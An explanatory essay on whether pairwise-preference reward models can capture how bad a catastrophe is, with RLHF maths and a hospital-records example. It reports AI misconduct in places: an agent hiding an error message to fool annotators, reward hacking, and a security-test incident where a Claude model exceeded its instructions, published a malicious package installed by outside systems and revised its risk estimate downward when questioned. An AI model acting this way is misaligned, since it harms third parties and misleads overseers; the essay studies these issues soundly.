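# Whether reward models trained on pairwise preferences can represent how bad a catastrophe is

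## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what would it mean for it to represent magnitude?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer or a sequence of actions. Developers use the score to train another model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities such as tact or caution, which nobody knows how to write down as a rule but which human judges, called annotators, recognise when they compare two answers.

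A pairwise comparison records which of two answers an annotator prefers, but not by how much. Preferring a polite email to a curt one produces the same kind of label as preferring an intact archive to a ruined one. A reward model trained on these labels gives each answer a numerical score, and the gaps between scores look like measurements of how much better one answer is than another. Whether they are matters little for most answers, but it may matter a good deal for catastrophes, because a system that takes risks in pursuit of a high score will take too many if a catastrophe scores too close to an ordinary mistake.

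### From two answers to a score

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the standard process in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and collect two answers to one prompt. In their example, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to plead being busy. The annotator marks the apology as better, and the developers record the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some annotators also grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model.

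The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number. Developers commonly keep the number at the last token of the answer and discard the output at every earlier token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a large reward model with 72 billion parameters.

Fitting the score requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it as follows. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Then write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which lets the score be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

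P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, r(A) − r(B). Training looks for network weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all the pairs in the dataset, of

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

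Some values give a feel for the scale.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scored answer | Odds | Loss if the annotator did choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 0.007 |

Each extra point of gap between the two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 3 points, the loss is 3.05, about 60 times the loss for the same gap in the right direction. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

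Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions that would justify using the logistic function rather than another curve. Every answer has a fixed true utility, and each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. If the differences between biases follow a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution instead gives the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

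On this account, the gap measures how reliably people pick one answer over the other. It is large when hardly anyone has a bias strong enough to reverse the choice. Reliability may well go along with importance, but it can also be high when little is at stake. For example, nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled word to an obvious typo, even though nobody minds the typo much.

### Why the zero is arbitrary

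Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, because the gap (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) still equals r(A) − r(B). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this holds even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of −10 is therefore neither good nor bad until one knows how other answers to the same prompt scored. In statistical terms, Zeng and colleagues point out that no single reward function fits the comparisons best unless one first fixes the score of a reference answer.

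Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across datasets, so the raw numbers can mislead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes this warning and scores that illustrate it. Its developers ran one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, over several public collections of human preferences. In Arena Human Preference, the chosen answers averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. Read as absolute grades, these scores would make the rejected answers in Arena Human Preference far better than the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. Only the gaps within each collection (4.98 and 4.18) bear on what annotators preferred.

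The arbitrary zero does no harm in the last stage of the pipeline either. Here developers train the policy, which is the model that will answer users. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. For each prompt, training maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

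where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them. A constant added to every score raises this total by the same amount whatever the policy does, so it alters no choice. Stretching the gaps does alter choices: doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### A hospital's records

Suppose an AI agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new system. It can work quickly, or work slowly and check each step. The move can end in four ways.

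| Outcome | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and clean | +1 | +1 |
| Slow and clean | 0 | 0 |
| Muddled: duplicates and misfiled entries for staff to sort out | −1 | −1 |
| The only copy destroyed | −1,000,000 | −10 |

All of these numbers, including the reward model's −10, are made up for this example. One unit is the benefit of a quick clean move over a slow clean one, so the true value of −1,000,000 means that losing the hospital's archive is a million times as bad as losing that benefit.

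*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, a small reward model that ranks an agent's possible plans for repairing damage it has done on a computer. The researchers trained the model on 1,130 human preference examples, each with a scenario, a description of the computer's state, a chosen plan and a rejected plan. The examples do not record how bad the damage would be under the rejected plan.

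In the hospital example, the learned scores rank every outcome correctly, with destruction below muddle, muddle below a slow clean move, and so on. Muddle scores 9 points above destruction, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that annotators will choose the destroyed archive over the muddled one about once in 8,000 comparisons. With the true values, it predicts that they effectively never will. A developer who tested the learned scores and the true values on a few hundred new comparisons would see no difference between them.

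### Order, size and gambles

The two columns contain the same ordinal information, meaning that they rank the outcomes in the same order. Any change to the numbers that keeps the order preserves this information, so the destroyed archive could be scored −2 instead of −1,000,000. For some purposes, the order is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because it is used to pick out the good ones, and any increasing transformation of the true reward would rank them the same way.

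Cardinal information concerns the relative sizes of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if one temperature rise is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. In the hospital example, the drop from a slow clean move to a destroyed archive is 1,000,000 times the step from slow to quick in the true values, but only 10 times that step in the learned scores. Changing a scale's zero or unit doesn't change these ratios, so the two columns differ greatly as cardinal scales.

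The standard answer to what could make one outcome "a million times worse" than another comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem about choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with stated probabilities. Their axioms, as Lambert lists them, are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness means that a person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is as good as the middle outcome for certain. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers. Someone whose choices satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes'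 utilities weighted by their probabilities. Those utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem gives a recipe for measuring the archive. Set a slow clean move at 0 and a quick clean one at 1. Offer the hospital's managers a choice between the slow move for certain and a gamble that destroys the only copy with probability p and otherwise ends quickly and cleanly. Then vary p until they no longer care which they get. If U is the utility of destruction, that point satisfies

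(1 − p) × 1 + p × U = 0, so U = −(1 − p)/p

Managers who become indifferent at a one in 1,000,001 chance of losing the archive have a utility of −1,000,000 for that loss, while those who become indifferent at one in 11 have a utility of −10. The probability at which they become indifferent, p, is the break-even probability, and it makes a vague statement about badness definite by specifying which risks are worth running. An agent that maximised the expected learned score would take the quick route at any risk of destruction below about 9 percent.

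A Bradley–Terry gap is different from a utility difference of this kind, though the two are easy to confuse because both tie a number to a probability. The gap reflects the chance that an annotator picks A over B when both are fully in view, whereas the utility difference depends on the chance that a gamble turns out badly. Ordinary preference data record choices between two finished answers and contain no gambles, so the theorem explains what cardinal scores would mean but does not show that RLHF produces them. Lambert goes further, arguing that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a scalar reward even though essentially none of its conditions hold. Annotators' preferences change over time, depend on framing, and can be cyclic when the options are complex. This objection also applies to the managers' answers about p, but not to the definition.

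### Output, data and use

Discussions of whether a reward model "can represent" a catastrophe tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the network can output a number like −1,000,000. It can, because its last layer is a weighted sum with no floor or ceiling, and a developer could produce enormous scores by scaling up the weights.

It is much less clear whether the data determine that number. In Zhao's example, an annotator prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't record how much the annotator valued caution or brevity. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, and the model has to score most answers by their resemblance to others. Even with unlimited comparisons, inferring anything about value from a gap in scores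 requires assumptions about how annotators err.

Training may also discard a magnitude that the score contains. *Rufus-Air* reports an example from a stage that trained the model to search the web, where the judge was a language model instead of a Bradley–Terry model. The training method compares sixteen attempts at the same task, and a common variant divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose one attempt succeeds and fifteen fail. After the division, the success receives +3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1. The developers dropped the division for this reason, and in a paired test the version without it did better at every matched evaluation.

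### Where developers still use pairwise reward models

By 2026 the Bradley–Terry reward model was one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts current practice into human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Rubrics break quality into explicit criteria, and a language model judges each one separately. Developers often combine these sources. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, NVIDIA's team sends each training example to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task.

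For open-ended answers, several large developers have moved from reward models that output only a score to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in text before giving a verdict. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a scalar Bradley–Terry model in December 2025. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), replaced that with a model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reason for using generative models is that they generalise better, which lowers the risk that the policy finds poor answers that score highly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave up scalar reward models altogether, and that the model being trained now judges answers itself using rubrics.

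Developers still use the older design where it takes little compute and works well enough. *Rufus-Air* uses an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model for its final stage, which targets concise, helpful and harmless answers. Over that stage, the win rate on a creative-writing test rose from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. The developers put it last because a learned reward is easy to game and they wanted to optimize against it for as short a time as possible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved more when scaled to 32 billion.

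Newer designs still use comparisons. NVIDIA trains its generative reward models on human preference data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes scoring every answer against a fixed answer from another company's model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that judging answers in pairs produces relative preferences, which are awkward to use directly as rewards. It proposes scoring each answer separately against its rubric.

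A checkable reward doesn't necessarily represent magnitude either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that being able to verify an answer does not determine how much to reward it. NVIDIA's programming tasks give a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. A similar check on the hospital's records would give 0 to both a muddled archive and a destroyed one.

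## When does the size of the gap change behaviour, and when is the order enough?

Scoring a destroyed archive at −10 instead of −1,000,000 often makes no difference to what a trained system does. Suppose the system drafts several commands and runs the one the reward model scores highest. One command is certain to delete the only copy of a hospital's records, and another is certain to leave some duplicates. If the deletion command scores lower than the other, the system won't run it, whether the gap is 9 points or a hundredth of a point. For choices like this, the reward model only has to rank the commands correctly.

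### When the results are certain

A trained policy is a little different, because it keeps some probability on every answer that its starting model could have given. Written out answer by answer, the total that KL-regularised training maximises, score minus penalty, is

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over possible answers y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and π(y) is the trained policy's probability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the solution:

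π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, rearrange the solution as r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z and substitute it into the first formula. The starting model cancels, which leaves

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the total is highest when π equals π*.

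Dividing the solution for a bad answer by the solution for a good one removes Z and shows what training does to the odds between them:

odds of bad against good after training = odds before training × exp( −gap/β )

In the hospital example, the learned scores put destruction 10 points below a slow clean move.

| β | What a gap of 10 does to the odds of the bad output |
|---|---|
| 10 | multiplies them by 0.37 |
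| 1 | multiplies them by 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | multiplies them by 0.000000002, or about 1 in 485 million |
| 0.1 | multiplies them by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With the true gap of a million, the odds would be effectively zero in every row. At β = 0.1, the learned gap also makes them effectively zero, so the missing 999,990 points don't matter there.

They could matter at β = 1 if the system runs enough jobs. If the starting model issued the deleting command once for every 1,000 safe ones, the trained policy would issue it about once in 22 million. Over 100 million jobs, it would delete four or five archives. A developer could prevent nearly all of these losses by halving β, without learning anything more about how bad they are. The calculation describes the exact optimum, which real training only approaches, and assumes that nothing rescales the scores during training. It also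 treats each prompt separately, although a network with limited capacity may have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another.

### When the results are uncertain

The position changes when the system chooses an action and the world decides how it turns out. Let the safe action score 0. The risky action gains g if it goes well, and loses L with probability p. Its expected score is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

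which is positive only when

p < g / (g + L)

The right-hand side, the break-even probability, depends only on the ratio of L to g, so exaggerating the benefit of speed has the same effect as understating the harm. For the quick route, where g is 1, the limits are the same as before, 1 in 11 with the learned loss and about 1 in a million with the true loss.

The next table assumes that the quick route either finishes cleanly or destroys the archive. The slow route is worth 0 throughout.

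| Chance of destroying the archive | Expected learned score of the quick route | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +1.00 | −9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +0.99 | −999 |
| 1 in 20 | +0.45 | −49,999 |
| 1 in 5 | −1.20 | −199,999 |

The learned scores give the right decision in the first and last rows, where the risk is tiny or large. In between, they favour a gamble that the hospital would never accept. A compressed score therefore does more harm the more often the system faces risks in that middle range, and nearly all the risks faced by a careful agent working on important systems might fall there.

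The agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly, because reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if attempts at it score well on average. At a risk of 1 in 20, the quick route averages +0.45. Lowering β all but eliminated the command that was certain to delete the archive, but here it makes the quick route more likely, because a weaker penalty lets the policy follow the scores more closely even when they are wrong about the gamble. Training multiplies the odds of the quick route by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 90 at β = 0.1.

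*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble to prove that a ranking of outcomes can leave the best action undetermined. A safe action scores 0. A risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. In both cases, an annotator who never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes an error-free annotator, since the frequency of errors might otherwise carry some information about the size of the gaps between outcomes.

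### Judging the action instead of the outcome

Annotators could avoid this problem by comparing actions, with their risks, instead of outcomes. Suppose they prefer "move the records slowly" to "move the records quickly, with a 1 in 20 chance of losing them". Their preference already accounts for both how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. The order of the scores is then enough, because a system that picks the higher-scoring plan will choose correctly if the reward model scores the quick plan lower by any margin.

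Knox and colleagues formalise this idea with regret, the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action taken. When the win is worth 11, taking the gamble has a regret of 0 even if it loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. An annotator who judges by regret therefore prefers the losing gamble to the safe choice. When the win is worth 9, the same annotator prefers the safe choice even to a winning gamble, so the two cases now produce different labels. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also point out that such an annotator ranks lotteries, which is what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires for a cardinal scale.

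In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that when annotators judge decisions, an ordinary reward model's score approximates the negative of regret, known as the optimal advantage. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores lower, so the system can choose the highest-scoring action without planning ahead. At a 1 in 20 risk, the quick route would score −49,999. Knox and colleagues argue that this interpretation fits the fine-tuning of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which treats the score as a full evaluation of a reply and ignores later turns. If a developer adds up such scores over a long task, errors in them can reward the system for going round in circles.

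There is limited evidence on whether people judge decisions. For the 2022 paper, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step had a small cost. Regret predicted their choices better than the points collected along the path did, and the resulting reward functions led to better policies. People evidently considered where a path was heading as well as what had happened on it. But every move had a guaranteed result, so the experiment can't show whether people give the right weight to a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

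*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies training and interfaces that may encourage annotators to judge in the way developers intend. In one experiment, people saw the calculated regret or the calculated total reward while they compared two paths. An interface for the hospital's annotators could likewise display the chance of losing the archive, but not the regret, because calculating regret requires the value of the archive, which is the missing number. The paper also notes that most feedback on language models concerns single-step decisions, where judging by regret differs little from judging by total reward. The difference is more likely to matter for agents, whose commands set off events that the annotator may never see.

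Even a sound verdict applies only to the level of risk the annotator considered. Rejecting the quick route at a risk of 1 in 20 doesn't settle whether to take it at 1 in 20,000. A reward model trained on verdicts at many levels of risk could learn where the answer changes, but those verdicts would then have measured the break-even probability, and therefore the size of the loss.

### When annotators cannot see the risk

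Annotators often see only how one attempt turned out. If they judge that result while the reward model scores the plan, a quick plan with a 1 in 20 risk of destroying the archive will beat the slow plan in 95 percent of comparisons and lose in the other 5 percent. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels puts the quick plan log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points, above the slow one, regardless of how severe the loss is. The system would accept a risk of up to 1 in 2, because until then the quick plan would still win most comparisons. Under the learned scores for outcomes, it would accept a risk of only up to 1 in 11.

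Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They call anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They also show that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however much data it has. Bradley–Terry training recovers this ranking if the hidden factors add the same kind of random variation to every option, except with some unusual distributions. A rare disaster that threatens only the quick route breaks that condition.

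They propose having the reward model output a spread of possible scores and judging each answer by the low end of the spread. They tested this on a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. The best version that used the low end did so for 13 percent, with a small drop in accuracy on helpfulness. In the hospital's case, the developer might learn from a wide spread that the quick plan sometimes goes badly, but not how badly, because the spread would still come from wins and losses.

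Annotators who judge the action may also get the risk wrong because they can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fails to install some graphics drivers and hides the error message by redirecting it. The annotator prefers the resulting clean log to one that shows the same failure. The paper assumes that annotators estimate expected value from what they can see, and proves that, even with unlimited comparisons, training then favours the policy whose visible record looks best. This can happen even if annotators know the true severity. An annotator might correctly value the lost archive at −1,000,000 but infer from a tidy log that the risk was 1 in 10 million, which makes the quick route worth +0.9. If the agent had skipped the backup and the real risk was 1 in 100, the quick route was worth about −9,999.

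An annotator's mistaken beliefs can also distort what the reward model learns about their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure. They choose a path that leaves the grid on the left because they wrongly believe it brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. A learner that treats the person's beliefs as correct will assign value to the left edge itself. Likewise, if annotators approve a risky move because they think a backup exists, a learner might score losing the archive as a minor harm. The paper proposes fitting two functions, one for the reward on the path shown and one for what the person expects afterwards. Under its axioms, the first function recovers the person's goals even if the expectations are wrong. An ordinary reward model combines reward and expectations in a single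 score.

Showing annotators the consequences before they judge can correct some of these beliefs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots, using a language model in place of human annotators, and then tested both on 200 people. One chatbot learned from verdicts given right after the conversation, the other from verdicts given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. Users of the first chatbot initially rated it 3.74 out of 5, but only 2.65 after learning whether the product met their needs, and 64 percent regretted the purchase. Users of the second rated it 3.69 before and 3.71 after, and 23 percent regretted the purchase.

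Comparing simulated outcomes works well for a television that lacks the promised resolution, because the defect shows up whenever the buyer needs that feature. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance would appear in about one of every 1,000 simulated outcomes, and the label would record only that the plan lost that comparison. For rare disasters, annotators need to see the probability as well as the outcome.

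### Agents that estimate the risk themselves

After training, annotators no longer judge each action, so an agent must judge for itself how likely it is to do harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In the one that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the real internet. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

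Investigators later returned to an early point in the run and asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it gave 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most and added that the current step was only to register a throwaway account. For an agent that maximises expected value, going ahead at 5 percent makes sense only if the harm when the target is real is less than 19 times the gain when it isn't. At 1 percent, the limit is 99 times.

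The model did not behave much like such an agent, though. With stronger signs just before it committed to the upload that the internet was real, its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays regardless. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

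The model also underweighted evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated about 1 percent of them that way in its reasoning. An agent that discounts evidence this much would take too many risks even if its scores had exactly the right scale.

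Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and does not attribute the incidents to the scale of a reward. It thinks leaving out some alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. Some models also did worse than others on a related problem, attempts to escape from test environments. Anthropic suspects the main reason was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks.

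## Could unlimited comparisons reveal how much worse a catastrophe is?

In theory they could, if annotators sometimes choose the worse outcome and do so at a rate that depends in a known way on the gap in value between the two outcomes. If they err more often when the outcomes are close in value, for example, their error rate is evidence of the size of the gap. Annotators who never err would prefer a muddled archive to a destroyed one every time, whether the destroyed one is worth −10 or −1,000,000, so repeating the comparison wouldn't show how much worse it is.

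### What each kind of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what a learner could infer about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. It does this by working out which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. If replacing a reward of −10 with −1,000,000 leaves the data unchanged, no algorithm can determine from the data which value is right. The paper applies this method to sequences of actions. The value of a sequence, called its return, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted.

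| What annotators supply | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|
| Error-free choices between sequences | The order of the returns |
| Choices with Boltzmann noise | The size of every gap between returns |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over sequences | The returns, up to the choice of zero and unit |

Boltzmann noise is the Bradley–Terry model's pattern of errors, with each gap multiplied by an adjustable sharpness, written here as η. At a high η, annotators rarely choose the worse sequence. If they judge the same pair over and over, the learner eventually knows P, the chance that they prefer A to B, and can solve for the gap between the returns, G(A) and G(B):

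G(A) − G(B) = (1/η) × log( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose η is 1. If annotators choose a quick clean move over a slow clean one 73.1 percent of the time, the reward gap is 1. If they choose the muddled archive over the destroyed one 8,103 times for every time they do the opposite, the gap is 9. Skalse and colleagues point out that annotators are therefore more informative when they make mistakes at a rate that depends on the gap than when they make none.

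The theorem needs unlimited data. With the true values, annotators would choose the destroyed archive about once in 10^434,294 comparisons. An infinite dataset contains that mistake, but no real dataset will contain it.

Error-free choices can sometimes reveal more than the table suggests, because the return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards. Suppose an annotator would rather see 1,000 archives muddled one after another than a single archive destroyed. If each muddle is worth −1 and there is no discounting, destruction must be worth less than −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of this sort determine every reward up to the choice of unit in some environments, but only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero in others. Which result holds depends on the sequences the environment allows, and an environment where an agent moves one hospital's records contains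 no sequence with 1,000 muddled archives.

Lotteries reveal the size of a loss even when people make no mistakes. The hospital managers reveal it by naming the risk at which they would switch to the slow route.

When annotators judge actions by expected value, their answers may not show how good those actions would be if the risks changed. Suppose a clean finish is worth 1 and destruction is worth −1,000,000. At a 1 in 20 risk of destruction, the quick route is worth −49,999 on average. It is worth the same if a clean finish is worth about −52,630 and destruction is worth −10, so annotators who judge only the action at that risk give the same answers in both cases. If a backup then cuts the risk to 1 in 10 million, the quick route is worth +0.9 under the first pair of values and about −52,630 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that data that depend only on the expected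 value of each action put essentially no constraint on what the learned reward implies once the probabilities have changed.

### Whether mistakes measure harm

The result for noisy choices holds only if annotators err in exactly the way the learner assumes. Skalse and colleagues stress this, and note that many other patterns of error would not reveal how much better one option is than another. Suppose that annotators choose the better of two emails 75 percent of the time, and the better of two archives all but once in a million times. How much larger the gap between the archives is then depends on which curve the learner assumes, as the next table shows for three curves.

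| Assumed distribution of errors | Gap between the emails | Gap between the archives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1.10 | 13.8 | 13 |
| Gaussian (Thurstone) | 0.67 | 4.75 | 7 |
| Cauchy, which allows occasional enormous errors | 1.00 | 318,310 | 318,310 |

Researchers can partly check the curve by comparing three answers in pairs. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 90 percent of the time under the logistic curve, 91 percent under the Gaussian and 85 percent under the Cauchy. But the logistic and Gaussian curves are almost indistinguishable here, even though their results for the archives differ by a factor of nearly two. A curve that fits everyday comparisons may also stop fitting when choices are nearly unanimous, as they are in comparisons involving catastrophes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference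 Data for Post-Training*, regard such noise models as mostly unverifiable and doubt that noise consistently indicates how strongly people prefer something.

Even with the right curve, it isn't obvious what the scale measures. The Gaussian model comes from Thurstone's idea of scaling things by how easily people confuse them. Each item has a fixed position on the scale, but people's impressions of it vary from one judgment to the next, following a bell curve centered on that position. They choose the item with the higher impression. The less often people get the order of two items wrong, the farther apart the items are. Sun and colleagues describe the same model in terms of two players whose performance varies from game to game.

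The scale's unit is the width of the bell curve, which measures how inconsistent annotators are. If annotators became twice as consistent, every gap on the scale would double, even though no outcome had become better or worse. A uniform change like this would be harmless because the ratios between gaps would stay the same. But if a clearer display made only the archive comparisons easier, losing the archive would appear to have become worse relative to everything else.

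Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that annotators reject dangerously wrong medical advice about as often as they reject an obvious spelling error, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important.

The scores may even rank a trivial error as worse than a serious one, because how reliably people choose the better answer depends on how visible the difference is as well as on how much it matters. Suppose 99 percent of annotators reject an answer with a typo, but only 60 percent notice that an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. The Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose, so the typo looks about eleven times as bad. More annotators would only make that figure more precise.

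Developers also rarely collect the repeated judgments that the theory requires. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually at most one person labels each comparison. They prove that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, however small the margins.

A neural network can partly make up for a lack of repeated comparisons by pooling comparisons of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the estimated reward gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But their error bound grows without limit as choices approach unanimity, and they advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

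Another way to measure how much worse one outcome is than another is to compare the strength of people's preferences, which ordinary preference labels don't record. For example, an annotator might judge that the step from a muddled archive to a destroyed one is larger than the step from a polite email to a curt one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by preference strength determines the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

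### One unit for every prompt

Training that improves a model's answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another, so developers need to compare the gain on one with the loss on the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if an algorithm receives only labels of which answer is better, no number of labels is enough to guarantee that it chooses the developer's favourite among the available models.

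The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose models A and B behave identically except on these prompts. A preserves a hospital's archive but writes a curt email, while B destroys the archive but writes a polite email. One developer works with real patients' records, while another is preparing a demonstration with invented records and cares mostly about the email.

| Developer | Value of preserving the archive | Value of the polite email | Better model |
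|---|---|---|---|
| Working with real records | 1,000,000 | 1 | A |
| Preparing a demonstration | 1 | 5 | B |

Both developers label the preserved archive as better than the destroyed one and the polite email as better than the curt one. The algorithm receives the same data from each and has the same two models to choose from, so it must give both developers the same model. A is wrong for the developer preparing the demonstration, and B is wrong for the one with real records. Collecting more labels would only repeat the same two preferences, and choosing at random would sometimes give each developer the wrong model.

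The difficulty would disappear if a third model both preserved the archive and wrote a polite email, because the labels are enough to identify a model that is best on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum expect trade-offs to be common, since training has to keep the model close to its starting point and the network has limited capacity. In one training run they tracked, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts ended up higher than at the start.

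They also work out which scores would settle such trade-offs. If the developer's preferences between models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is a score r(x, y) for each answer y to each prompt x, and the developer prefers whichever model has the higher total expected score over all prompts. Two sets of scores represent the same preferences exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

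where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt, and b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt.

Each prompt's scores can have their own zero, as with Bradley–Terry scores, but all prompts must share the same unit. Multiplying the email scores by 2 million and leaving the archive scores alone would keep every answer to the email prompt in the right order, but the polite email would then outweigh the real archive, and the developer with real records would appear to prefer B.

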